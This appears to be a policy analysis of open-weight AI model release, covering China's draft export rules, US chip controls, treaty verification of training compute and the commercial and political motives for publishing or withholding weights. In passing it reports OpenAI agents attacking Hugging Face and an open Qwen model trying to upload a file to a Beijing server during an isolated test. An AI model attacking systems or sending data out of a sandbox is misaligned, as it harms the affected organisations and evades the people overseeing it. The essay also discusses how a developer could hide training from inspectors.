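On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed a draft rule that would require a licence to export model weights, including by publishing them, if the model meets any one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage. An examiner could settle the second test exactly by counting the parameters in the published file. K3, with 2.8 trillion, exceeds the parameter threshold, but the draft does not cover weights that are already public. ChinaTalk notes that this exemption gives developers a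 reason to rush out large models before the rule becomes final, and that they could also design models to stay just under 2 trillion parameters.

The draft does not explicitly define an open release as an export. In the meantime, the ministry requires exporters to register covered technology, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk suggests that this may refer to open releases. If so, a Chinese developer would have to weigh its government's licensing decision as well as anything foreign examiners might find.

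### Chips and the Entity List

American chip controls are a greater threat to Chinese developers than any of these compute thresholds, but weights are poor evidence of a breach. BIS (2026) issued a new rule in November to stop Chinese companies from getting around the restrictions by renting chips in other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

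The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed above, they could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 3,200 H100s in that time. If an examiner could show that a Chinese model had used that much compute, BIS would have a reason to ask where the chips were. But BIS could not tell from the estimate whether the chips were American or Chinese, or whether the supplier had a licence. The licensing duty also falls on chip suppliers and data-centre operators rather than on the Chinese customer.

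BIS maintains that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since October 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). An older model, such as one a Chinese firm trained on rented chips in 2024, could therefore also be evidence of a violation by the data centre. The data centre would have a reasonable defence, since BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

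BIS needs much less evidence to put a company on the Entity List. On 23 November 2026, it moved to add seven companies in South-East Asia, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. BIS cited a significant risk that the seven were or could become involved in diverting chips, but described no specific violation by Apex, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*, an Alibaba spokesperson called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. If suspicion is enough, even a shaky forensic finding could contribute to a listing. But withholding the weights would offer little protection, because BIS can list a company without any such finding.

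The US government can also decline to blacklist a company when its own officials recommend doing so. A committee of US departments approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026) attributes the story to Reuters, which relied on two unnamed people and dated the committee's decision to 2025. If the report is right, DeepSeek stayed off the list for diplomatic reasons, and further evidence from its published weights might have made no difference.

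An EU fine has a known maximum, but an Entity List designation can affect a developer's chip supply for years. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the EU's maximum fine for a small developer, €15 million, would have bought somewhat more than 500 H100s, about a sixth of the number needed for a three-month run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A listed company needs a licence for any product covered by US export rules, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BIS also gives some companies a "Footnote 4" designation, which extends the restriction to more foreign-made goods that use American technology (Tom's Hardware, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*).

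For a developer that relies on American chips, a listing would usually be worse than the fine. The difference is smaller for Chinese developers that already need licences for the most advanced chips and can no longer freely rent them abroad. They would mainly lose access to less powerful chips and other American products, and a listing would not stop anyone from downloading their models. Treasury sanctions could go further by cutting a developer off from customers and banks. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called sanctions "on the table" in the dispute over open models.

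### A ban on large training runs

The talks between the United States and China have not produced a limit on training compute. Before the summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the summit, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change from September, when he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). But neither government has said what the guardrails would require or when they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026), so a forensic examiner has nothing to check yet.

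The MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²², while allowing people to go on using existing models. The thresholds are low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and because better algorithms make models trained with the same compute more capable every year. Scher and colleagues propose enforcing the agreement with sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, by disrupting forbidden projects.

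Weights would reveal much more about compliance with these limits than with the EU's. A new model with 37 billion active parameters, as many as DeepSeek-V3, would cross 10²⁴ FLOP after 4.5 trillion training tokens, less than a third of what DeepSeek reported using. A new model the size of K3 would cross it after 1.6 trillion. It would be hard to believe that a developer had trained a competitive model of either size within the limit.

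Very sparse models would be harder to judge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has only about 5 billion active parameters and would need around 33 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in pre-training. That number is high but possible, so an examiner could not tell from the model's size that it was over the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate its actual training compute at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, a verifier might not need to estimate training compute. A dense model with 8 billion parameters would cross it after training on about 210 billion tokens, a small fraction of what developers now use. Almost any useful new language model of that size would therefore need approval, and the verifier could check whether the developer had obtained it. The developer might claim to have trained the model before the agreement began, but asking the model about later events could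 expose a false claim, and anyone can do that through an API.

### Examining models and monitoring chips

The main verification proposals do not rely on this kind of evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes first locating AI chips, then checking that known data centres are not using them for forbidden training runs. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras, for example, or rerun part of a declared job to see whether it matches the records. Whistleblowers and interviews with staff would provide further evidence.

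Scher and Thiergart also discuss checking models directly, but their aim is to let one country test another's model inside secure hardware that keeps the weights secret, and know that it is the same model the developer trained or deployed. Such a test would measure what the model can do, but it would not show how much compute went into training it.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals, including Scher and Thiergart's paper, the MIRI draft and the six-layer scheme from Baker and colleagues, into 34 categories. None of the categories is the examination of released models. This is only weak evidence that the proposals ignore the idea, because Koopmanschap and Barten set out to study hardware controls. The closest the proposals come to it is general references to open-source intelligence, which Scher and colleagues would use to find chips.

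If inspectors had reliable records of every large cluster, a developer could hide little from them by withholding its weights. But monitoring is likely to be much less complete when an agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, had located the facilities that house only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, and 1,000 could do so in a month. If inspectors did not know about such a cluster and no insider talked, its developer would have a strong reason to keep the weights private.

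Small clusters could remain a problem even under strict monitoring. The MIRI draft would allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A cluster of that size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban applies, but only 18 days to reach 10²², where monitoring starts. Someone who trained a small model on such a cluster without approval would be fairly safe from inspectors until they released it.

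A treaty could reduce the advantage of secrecy by giving a verifier access to unreleased weights. Baker and colleagues favour methods that let a verifier check models, data and code without learning their contents. They also note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, much as nuclear inspectors may presume the worst when a state refuses. A developer could then keep its weights from competitors, but not from the verifier unless it hid the model's existence.

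## Commercial reasons to publish weights and to keep them

The commercial gain a developer gives up by keeping its weights private depends on what it sells. A company that earns its revenue from API fees may lose money by publishing, while one that sells chips or cloud computing may profit.

### How free weights can pay

Outsiders adopt a model much more readily when they can download it. Alibaba's Qwen models passed 3 billion downloads in the six months to August 2026, as Rai reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counted 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Download counts can overstate the number of users, because one company's servers may fetch the same file many times. Alibaba also claims that other people have adapted its roughly 460 open models into more than 300,000 derivatives,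 usually through fine-tuning. Each derivative gives other developers another reason to learn the Qwen family, and Alibaba sells Qwen through its cloud in markets such as South-East Asia and Africa.

OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to hundreds of models, measures something closer to actual use by counting the tokens each model processes. Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* puts the share of Chinese models, most of them open-weight, at close to 60 per cent in the summer of 2026, almost three times their share in January. By early December it was 73 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for US models, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. But developers who use a marketplace are probably more sensitive to price than most customers. The UA.News article also cites an analysis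 by the Lowy Institute, a think tank, in which US models still had 81 per cent of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026.

Some customers want a model they can run on their own machines. The financial company Revolut hosted Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on its own servers for 2,000 engineers to program with, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the safeguards on commercial APIs blocked its defensive cybersecurity work, so it used a self-hosted open model of Chinese origin. A self-hosted model also keeps working if the developer or its government cuts off access, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June. These customers don't pay the developer per token, although some may buy support or a commercial licence.

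Firms that sell computing can earn money from a free model more directly. Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, partly to keep developers on its hardware, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. Amazon took a similar approach on 1 December 2026 when it unveiled Ergo, a model anyone may download and use commercially for free. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reports that Amazon also sells access to Ergo on its own cloud and Trainium chips, at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint, accepts that open models may bring work to a company's cloud and hardware but doubts the revenue will last, UA.News reports.

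Publishing weights can also help a developer that is short of chips, because other companies can serve its model on theirs. Amazon's cloud hosts models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. This matters most to Chinese developers because of American controls on advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had postponed releases because it had less access to such chips. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 generates up to 200 tokens a second at quiet times but only 70 to 80 at busy ones, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). An outside host could take on some of this traffic, though it would also collect the fees for it.

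The effect on investors is less clear. Zhipu's shares jumped in June after it opened GLM-5.2 (Chang, *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, 2026). Zhipu was then trying to win over users put off by rising American prices, and investors may have been responding to the prospect of gaining those users as much as to the published weights. Open releases may also help with recruitment, since researchers can show future employers and colleagues what they built, but this is hard to separate from the appeal of working at a successful laboratory.

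### What publication costs

The most obvious loss from publishing weights is hosting revenue. Any company with enough chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it without having to recover training costs. On the day of its release, Meta's Muse Spark Open was available from seven outside API platforms, including Together AI and Fireworks AI, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

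Some developers now use licences to limit this loss. Mistral Large 4, the flagship model of the French company Mistral, is free for anyone to run for their own business, but a company that wants to sell it as a service must buy a separate licence, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Meta attaches "limited commercial terms" to Muse Spark Open. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, but for GLM-5.3 it requires a security review from providers with revenue above $10 billion. Z.ai presents this as a safety measure, though it may also give the company leverage over the largest cloud providers.

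The second cost is pricing power. When several firms sell the same model, none can charge much more than the cost of running it. DeepSeek V4 Pro and the closed Grok 4.6 came out on the same day in August and were both in the top tier on outside benchmarks, but V4 Pro cost less than a seventh as much, according to Lv (2026), in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*. Figures from Vercel, another company that routes requests to many models, suggest a similar gap. Open-weight models handled about 71 per cent of the tokens on its service in September 2026, up from 7 per cent at the end of 2025, but accounted for only about 23 per cent of estimated spending, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. The average token from a closed model therefore cost about eight times as much as one from an open-weight model:

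(77 / 29) ÷ (23 / 71) ≈ 8

A developer could not expect to raise its price eightfold just by closing its weights. Much of the price gap exists because customers use the strongest closed models for their hardest tasks. Prices across the market have also fallen. On OpenRouter, the average price per paid token fell by 83 per cent between early January and mid-November 2026, as the volume of paid tokens grew 44-fold and spending grew only 7.6-fold.

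Publication also helps imitators. A rival can copy the architecture, fine-tune the model or train another model on its outputs (distillation), and the developer has no request logs that would show the copying. Closed weights give only partial protection, since a rival can also distil a model through an API. But American developers have strengthened their defences against this, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is finding distillation harder as a result.

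The value of a lead depends on its size. On 1 September 2026, the top four models in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks, were closed and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader and 60 per cent of its price, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). In November, Tom's Hardware put the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65 points and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its methods in the meantime, so the gap may not have grown by the full 15 points. A developer well behind the leaders has less to protect, because customers would pay less for its model even if it were closed.

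### Alibaba and Z.ai in 2026

Alibaba had kept its top models closed since late 2025, and it extended this practice in the spring of 2026. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reports that Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its cloud, while Z.ai kept the weights of GLM-5-Turbo private. Alibaba still published smaller models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which have 27 billion and 35 billion parameters. Its next flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, was also closed, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba did not disclose even its parameter count.

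ChinaTalk's explanation is that these companies needed money. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese government praised open source and spent heavily on chips, but gave laboratories little direct support. Closing a model was also less risky in China than abroad, because several American developers do not serve Chinese customers, so local firms face less competition.

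Chang's *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI* reports a more specific reason. Analysts thought competition in Alibaba's e-commerce business had hurt its profits and that it wanted more revenue from AI. Alibaba raised some cloud and storage prices by up to 34 per cent around the same time, and later started charging for Qwen Code, its programming tool. Meta was also planning a mix of open and closed models. It was reportedly considering open versions with fewer parameters, less post-training or some components removed. An examiner could learn less about the original model from such a version, but the reported reason for the changes was safety.

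By the summer, several firms had moved back towards open release. Z.ai gave subscribers GLM-5.2 on 13 June and promised an API and MIT-licensed weights for the following week, according to TMTPost's *智谱：GLM-5.2将面向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放*. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on 13 August, the day DeepSeek launched the official version of V4 Pro. It was the first model in Alibaba's top "Max" tier that anyone could download. Two weeks later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash, which it had tested anonymously under the name Ox Alpha, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

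Competition was probably a major reason for this. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before K3 appeared. Alibaba would have found it harder to sell a closed flagship once customers could download K3. Lv argues more generally that good open models put pressure on the prices of closed ones, and that a closed developer may also lose the outside developers who would have built on its work.

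The August release is difficult to square with the idea that Alibaba closed its spring models because it feared an estimate of their training compute. As its name indicates, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 95 billion active parameters. It would cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17.5 trillion training tokens, half of what Alibaba reported for Qwen3. If Alibaba used the full 36 trillion again, the total would be about twice the threshold:

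6 × 95 × 10⁹ × 36 × 10¹² ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Alibaba therefore gave outsiders good reason to think that its model was above the threshold. But the release is weak evidence of what Alibaba would do under a treaty that banned training above that threshold.

*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba again kept its flagship model's weights private when it launched the new version on 16 November, but gives no reason for the decision. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, Alibaba promised smaller open versions soon and added security measures after a series of incidents raised concerns about open-weight models and cyberattacks. In October, for example, the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test.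 Stan links this scrutiny to Alibaba's safety changes, not to its decision to keep the weights private. Cohere had examined the model's behaviour rather than how Alibaba trained it.

Alibaba said Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, 71 billion of them active, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. It had been less open about the size of Qwen3.7-Max. Since Alibaba disclosed Qwen4-Max's size, it does not seem to have closed the weights to hide it. By Alibaba's figures, the model would cross the EU threshold after training on about 23 trillion tokens. China's draft export rule is a more plausible regulatory motive, since the model exceeds the rule's licensing threshold of 2 trillion parameters. But Alibaba has not cited the draft, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November, after the draft had appeared.

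Z.ai also became more cautious that month, launching GLM-5.4 on 23 November for subscribers only. It said it would publish the weights once it had finished its safety work but gave no date. Xataka suspects that Z.ai is citing safety to justify making users pay. Z.ai had already begun raising prices with GLM-5.1, and it now has a well-known product to sell. A chip shortage could also lead it to ration access, but that would be a reason to let other companies host the model sooner.

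Several developers that do publish their flagships now sell access first:

| Model | First access | Weights published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | Promised for the following week | About a week |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 2026 | After the promised two weeks | About two weeks |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 23 days |
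| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | No date given | Open-ended |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | None announced | Closed |

A short delay in releasing the weights lets the developer be the only seller while the model is newest and still get the publicity and adoption that come with open weights. A delay of a few weeks makes little difference to a verifier, but if the delay is open-ended, the developer could end up never releasing the weights without announcing a change of policy.

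The companies and analysts in these accounts gave revenue, thin funding, competition, safety and scarce chips as reasons for developers' decisions. None mentioned forensic analysis or the risk of exposing undeclared compute. This is weak evidence that developers did not fear exposure, since a firm that did would be unlikely to say so. But the commercial reasons explain the sequence fairly well, including the summer releases, which fear of forensic analysis would not explain.

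### Meta, Mistral and the chip sellers

Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April. In August, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, it released the smaller Muse Glimmer with open weights. In October it published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Chen (2026) describes this as a partial reversal in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Meta had recently launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance.

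By November, therefore, Meta and Alibaba were each selling access to their strongest model and publishing others. Meta gives up some sales of Muse Spark but can still offer paying customers a better model. Neither company seems to have chosen this arrangement to avoid examination, but it does prevent examiners from getting the weights of their strongest models.

Mistral, by contrast, published its flagship. It advertises Large 4 as a European-trained model that customers can adapt and host themselves, which they could not do with an API-only model. Its investors seem comfortable with this. In September it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in what it called the largest equity round by any European technology company. The licence reserves to Mistral the right to sell hosted access, so it can publish the weights without giving up all of that revenue.

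Mistral also had more reason than most to worry about the EU's threshold, since it is based in Paris. Large 4 has about 52 billion active parameters and would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 32 trillion training tokens, a number within the range other developers have used. News.at reports that Mistral does not state in its documents whether the model falls into the AI Act's systemic-risk category. Mistral published the weights, which suggests that it either was confident of its legal position or considered the extra attention a minor drawback.

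Nvidia has gone furthest in opening its models. It published the training data and recipes for Nemotron 3 Ultra as well as the weights, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*. An examiner could estimate the number of training tokens much more accurately with the data than from the weights alone. Nvidia can publish this much because a competitor that copies Nemotron may well need Nvidia chips to run it.

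Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters (55 billion active), shows that demand for open weights was still growing at the end of the year. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on general AI, said that customers wanted American open-weight models because they were unsure about the security, regulation and continued availability of foreign ones. PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* says that the model costs a tenth as much as the closed models that outperform it. If American companies meet this demand with cheap open models, Chinese developers that stop releasing the weights of their flagship models may find it harder to win back foreign customers later.

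### How much revenue is at stake

No developer appears to have published its revenue from the same model with and without open weights, so any estimate has to be rough. Suppose, for example, that customers pay for 100 units of hosted use of an open-weight model, of which the developer serves 30 and other hosts serve 70. If the developer withholds the weights and charges the same price, it earns more as long as it serves more than 30 of the 100 units. If it can raise the price by half, it needs to serve only more than 20.

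The example assumes that the developer has enough chips. If it can serve only 30 units, it can't sell more after driving away the other hosts, so it gains only if it can charge more. Alibaba is better placed than Z.ai in this respect because it owns a large cloud business. The example also leaves out customers who host the model themselves. They pay nothing per token, but their engineers and derivative models help make the model popular, and many would switch to another open model rather than use an API.

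Competition from open models limits how much more a developer can charge for a closed model. Qwen3.7-Max cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 and $4.50, which is 40 per cent less and only 50 per cent more than Amazon charges for Ergo, whose weights are free. Alibaba kept the weights of both models private, which may have helped it keep customers but did not stop its prices from falling.

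Withholding weights would hurt Mistral commercially, because it promises customers control over their own systems, and would defeat much of Nvidia's purpose in building models. A developer whose model is clearly better than any open rival would lose substantial revenue by publishing, because customers will pay several times as much for the best closed models. Alibaba is somewhere in between. It moved its flagship from closed to open and back within a year, which suggests that the two options are fairly close in value, at least while it can attract developers with smaller open models. If so, even a small risk of exposure could lead it to withhold its flagship's weights.

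## Why governments want open models, and when they might restrict them

When foreigners build on Qwen, China gains in ways that often earn Alibaba nothing. A government may therefore want firms to publish weights even when the firms would earn more by keeping them private. It may also forbid a release that a firm wants to make. The effect of a compute cap on open release would depend on these political interests as well as the firms' own.

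### What a state gains when its firms' models spread

Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) argues that the country with the best model will not necessarily win the most influence. Much of the world needs reliable infrastructure, applications suited to local conditions, and financing. The country that supplies these will help shape how others run their schools, hospitals, police and regulators. Chinese models may only need to be good enough and cheaper than American ones to become the default in much of the Global South.

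Developers in some richer countries also build on Chinese weights. In March 2026, Rakuten launched Japan's largest model, Rakuten AI 3.0, with some funding from the Japanese government. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek-V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The Japanese laboratory Abeja and the makers of Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, started from Qwen. These developers will probably find it easier to move to the next model in the same Chinese family than to switch to a different family.

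Dependence on a Chinese open model gives China less leverage than dependence on an API would, because China cannot cut off someone who already has Qwen on a private server. It could still withhold the next version, or the cloud services and support that Chinese firms sell with the model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this approach to Huawei's earlier expansion in telecoms.

The lack of a remote off switch also makes open models attractive to foreign buyers. In June 2026, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the American order that briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign customers, and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Lawfare treats both releases as responses to the order. Nobody could have trained either model that quickly, so the order can only have affected their timing and marketing, but it did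 give Chinese developers a useful argument for their open models.

Open release eases the chip shortage for China as a whole, as it does for individual developers. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that Beijing cannot afford the computing power to serve the world from its own data centres. Suppose foreign companies process a trillion tokens a day with Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters. At two operations per active parameter for each token, they need:

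2 × 104 × 10⁹ × 10¹² ≈ 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP a day

This would use about 6,000 H100s at the speed assumed earlier for training, and probably more in practice, since chips usually run less efficiently when serving a model. A cap on training compute would not remove this benefit if, like the MIRI draft, it let people keep using existing models.

A government may also welcome open models because they put pressure on its rivals' prices. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, suggests that cheap Chinese models challenge the high prices of the large American AI companies, which may appeal to leaders who resent US chip controls. He also thinks people who build on Chinese technology might view China more favorably, though such goodwill is hard to measure.

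### Openness and control in China

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In the same speech he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI secure.

Webster sees Xi's support for open source as qualified, whereas Homeland Security Newswire describes it as unconditional. Xi offered four views on international AI development. The first was about openness, but the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he closed by asking for better safeguards against loss of control. Webster adds that Xi's phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a Chinese AI plan from 2017, before large language models existed. The phrase is therefore weak evidence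 that Xi had made up his mind about publishing weights.

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. Homeland Security Newswire expects WAICO to spread Chinese AI abroad but points out that it could also ration access. China's Commerce Ministry has since promised WAICO members easier access to technology exports for training, sharing technology and writing common rules, according to a ministry statement reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Membership could therefore give a country better access to Chinese technology while increasing China's influence over that country's standards.

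Before Xi spoke, Chinese officials had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to consider limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The Wire China reports that the options went as far as barring public release. China's standards body also began drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) saw a tiered system emerging, in which firms could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China.

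Webster argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. The government can stop Chinese firms from publishing weights, by law or other means. He infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, and asks what might change their minds about a later model.

He doubts that political dissent would lead China to restrict open models. Identity checks and surveillance would probably expose anyone who used a model to mobilise large numbers of Chinese citizens. Developers also train some political restraint into the weights, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Officials are therefore probably confident that they can control the domestic internet.

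Webster thinks it entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would lead China to restrict open models, though by August they evidently had not. He cites an American and British government assessment that recent Chinese models lagged significantly in offensive cyber capability. On this view, the risk grows as Chinese models catch up. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might come to see its best models as too dangerous to release openly because of cyber and biological risks.

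### The October draft and what followed

The Commerce Ministry's draft export controls of 16 October could be the start of such a change. They would require a licence to export the weights of some leading models, including any with at least 2 trillion parameters. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, said the draft signalled a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open weights.

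But the ministry says it would grant automatic licences for open-source releases, so firms could publish almost as soon as they filed the paperwork. It seems to regard an open release as an export, which the draft left unclear, but does not plan to stop it. The draft therefore explains Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed less well than the parameter threshold alone would suggest.

The proposed rules vary with how a foreign customer gets the model:

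| Route abroad for a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | Automatic licence |
| API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Provider's own cloud overseas | Automatic licence possible |
| Installing the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The heaviest burden would fall on a firm that gives a private copy to one foreign customer, rather than one that releases the weights to everybody, so the rules seem poorly suited to discouraging open release. But officials could later make the automatic licence discretionary without designing a new system. Their authority would also cover more models each year as models get larger. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Thorbecke concludes in *No,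 China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can stop the outflow, though it is not doing so now.

The draft would ban some exports outright, including models trained on what China calls "core data" and tools that generate malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Firms would need a licence to export models trained on the less sensitive "important data", unless such data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training set and the firm meets several other conditions, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Nobody could check that share from the weights, because the average error of *WARP* on GPT-2-Small was about a hundred times the 0.1 per cent limit. The ministry would therefore have to rely on the firm's records.

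The public consultation ended in mid-November. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) called the revision routine and repeated the promise of near-immediate approval for open-source releases. The controls were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Firms have had a temporary duty to register exports since October, though Akin's lawyers say it is not yet settled which activities they must register.

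Chinese developers acted before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The security company CrowdStrike had reported in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights, so concern about misuse can change what a firm publishes without stopping it from publishing.

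### The American debate

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also made a political case for open models. It argued that start-ups could adapt them without depending on a closed provider, and that companies and public agencies could use them without sending sensitive data to a vendor. It also said open models had "geostrategic value" because they might become global standards in some areas of business and research. The plan encouraged publication but left the decision to developers. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that governments promote openness but have done much less about its risks.

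A year later, in July 2026, some officials in Washington were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights, which Microsoft posted on its website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) and Nvidia also posted. The signatories compared open weights to open-source software, which they credited with giving American engineers a shared foundation of knowledge. Microsoft and Nvidia also have a commercial interest in open models, since both sell computing.

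Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its closed ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban and that he did not think such bans were useful. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The disagreement is therefore partly about how capable a model must be to count as dangerous, and Amodei's position would still allow restrictions on the strongest models.

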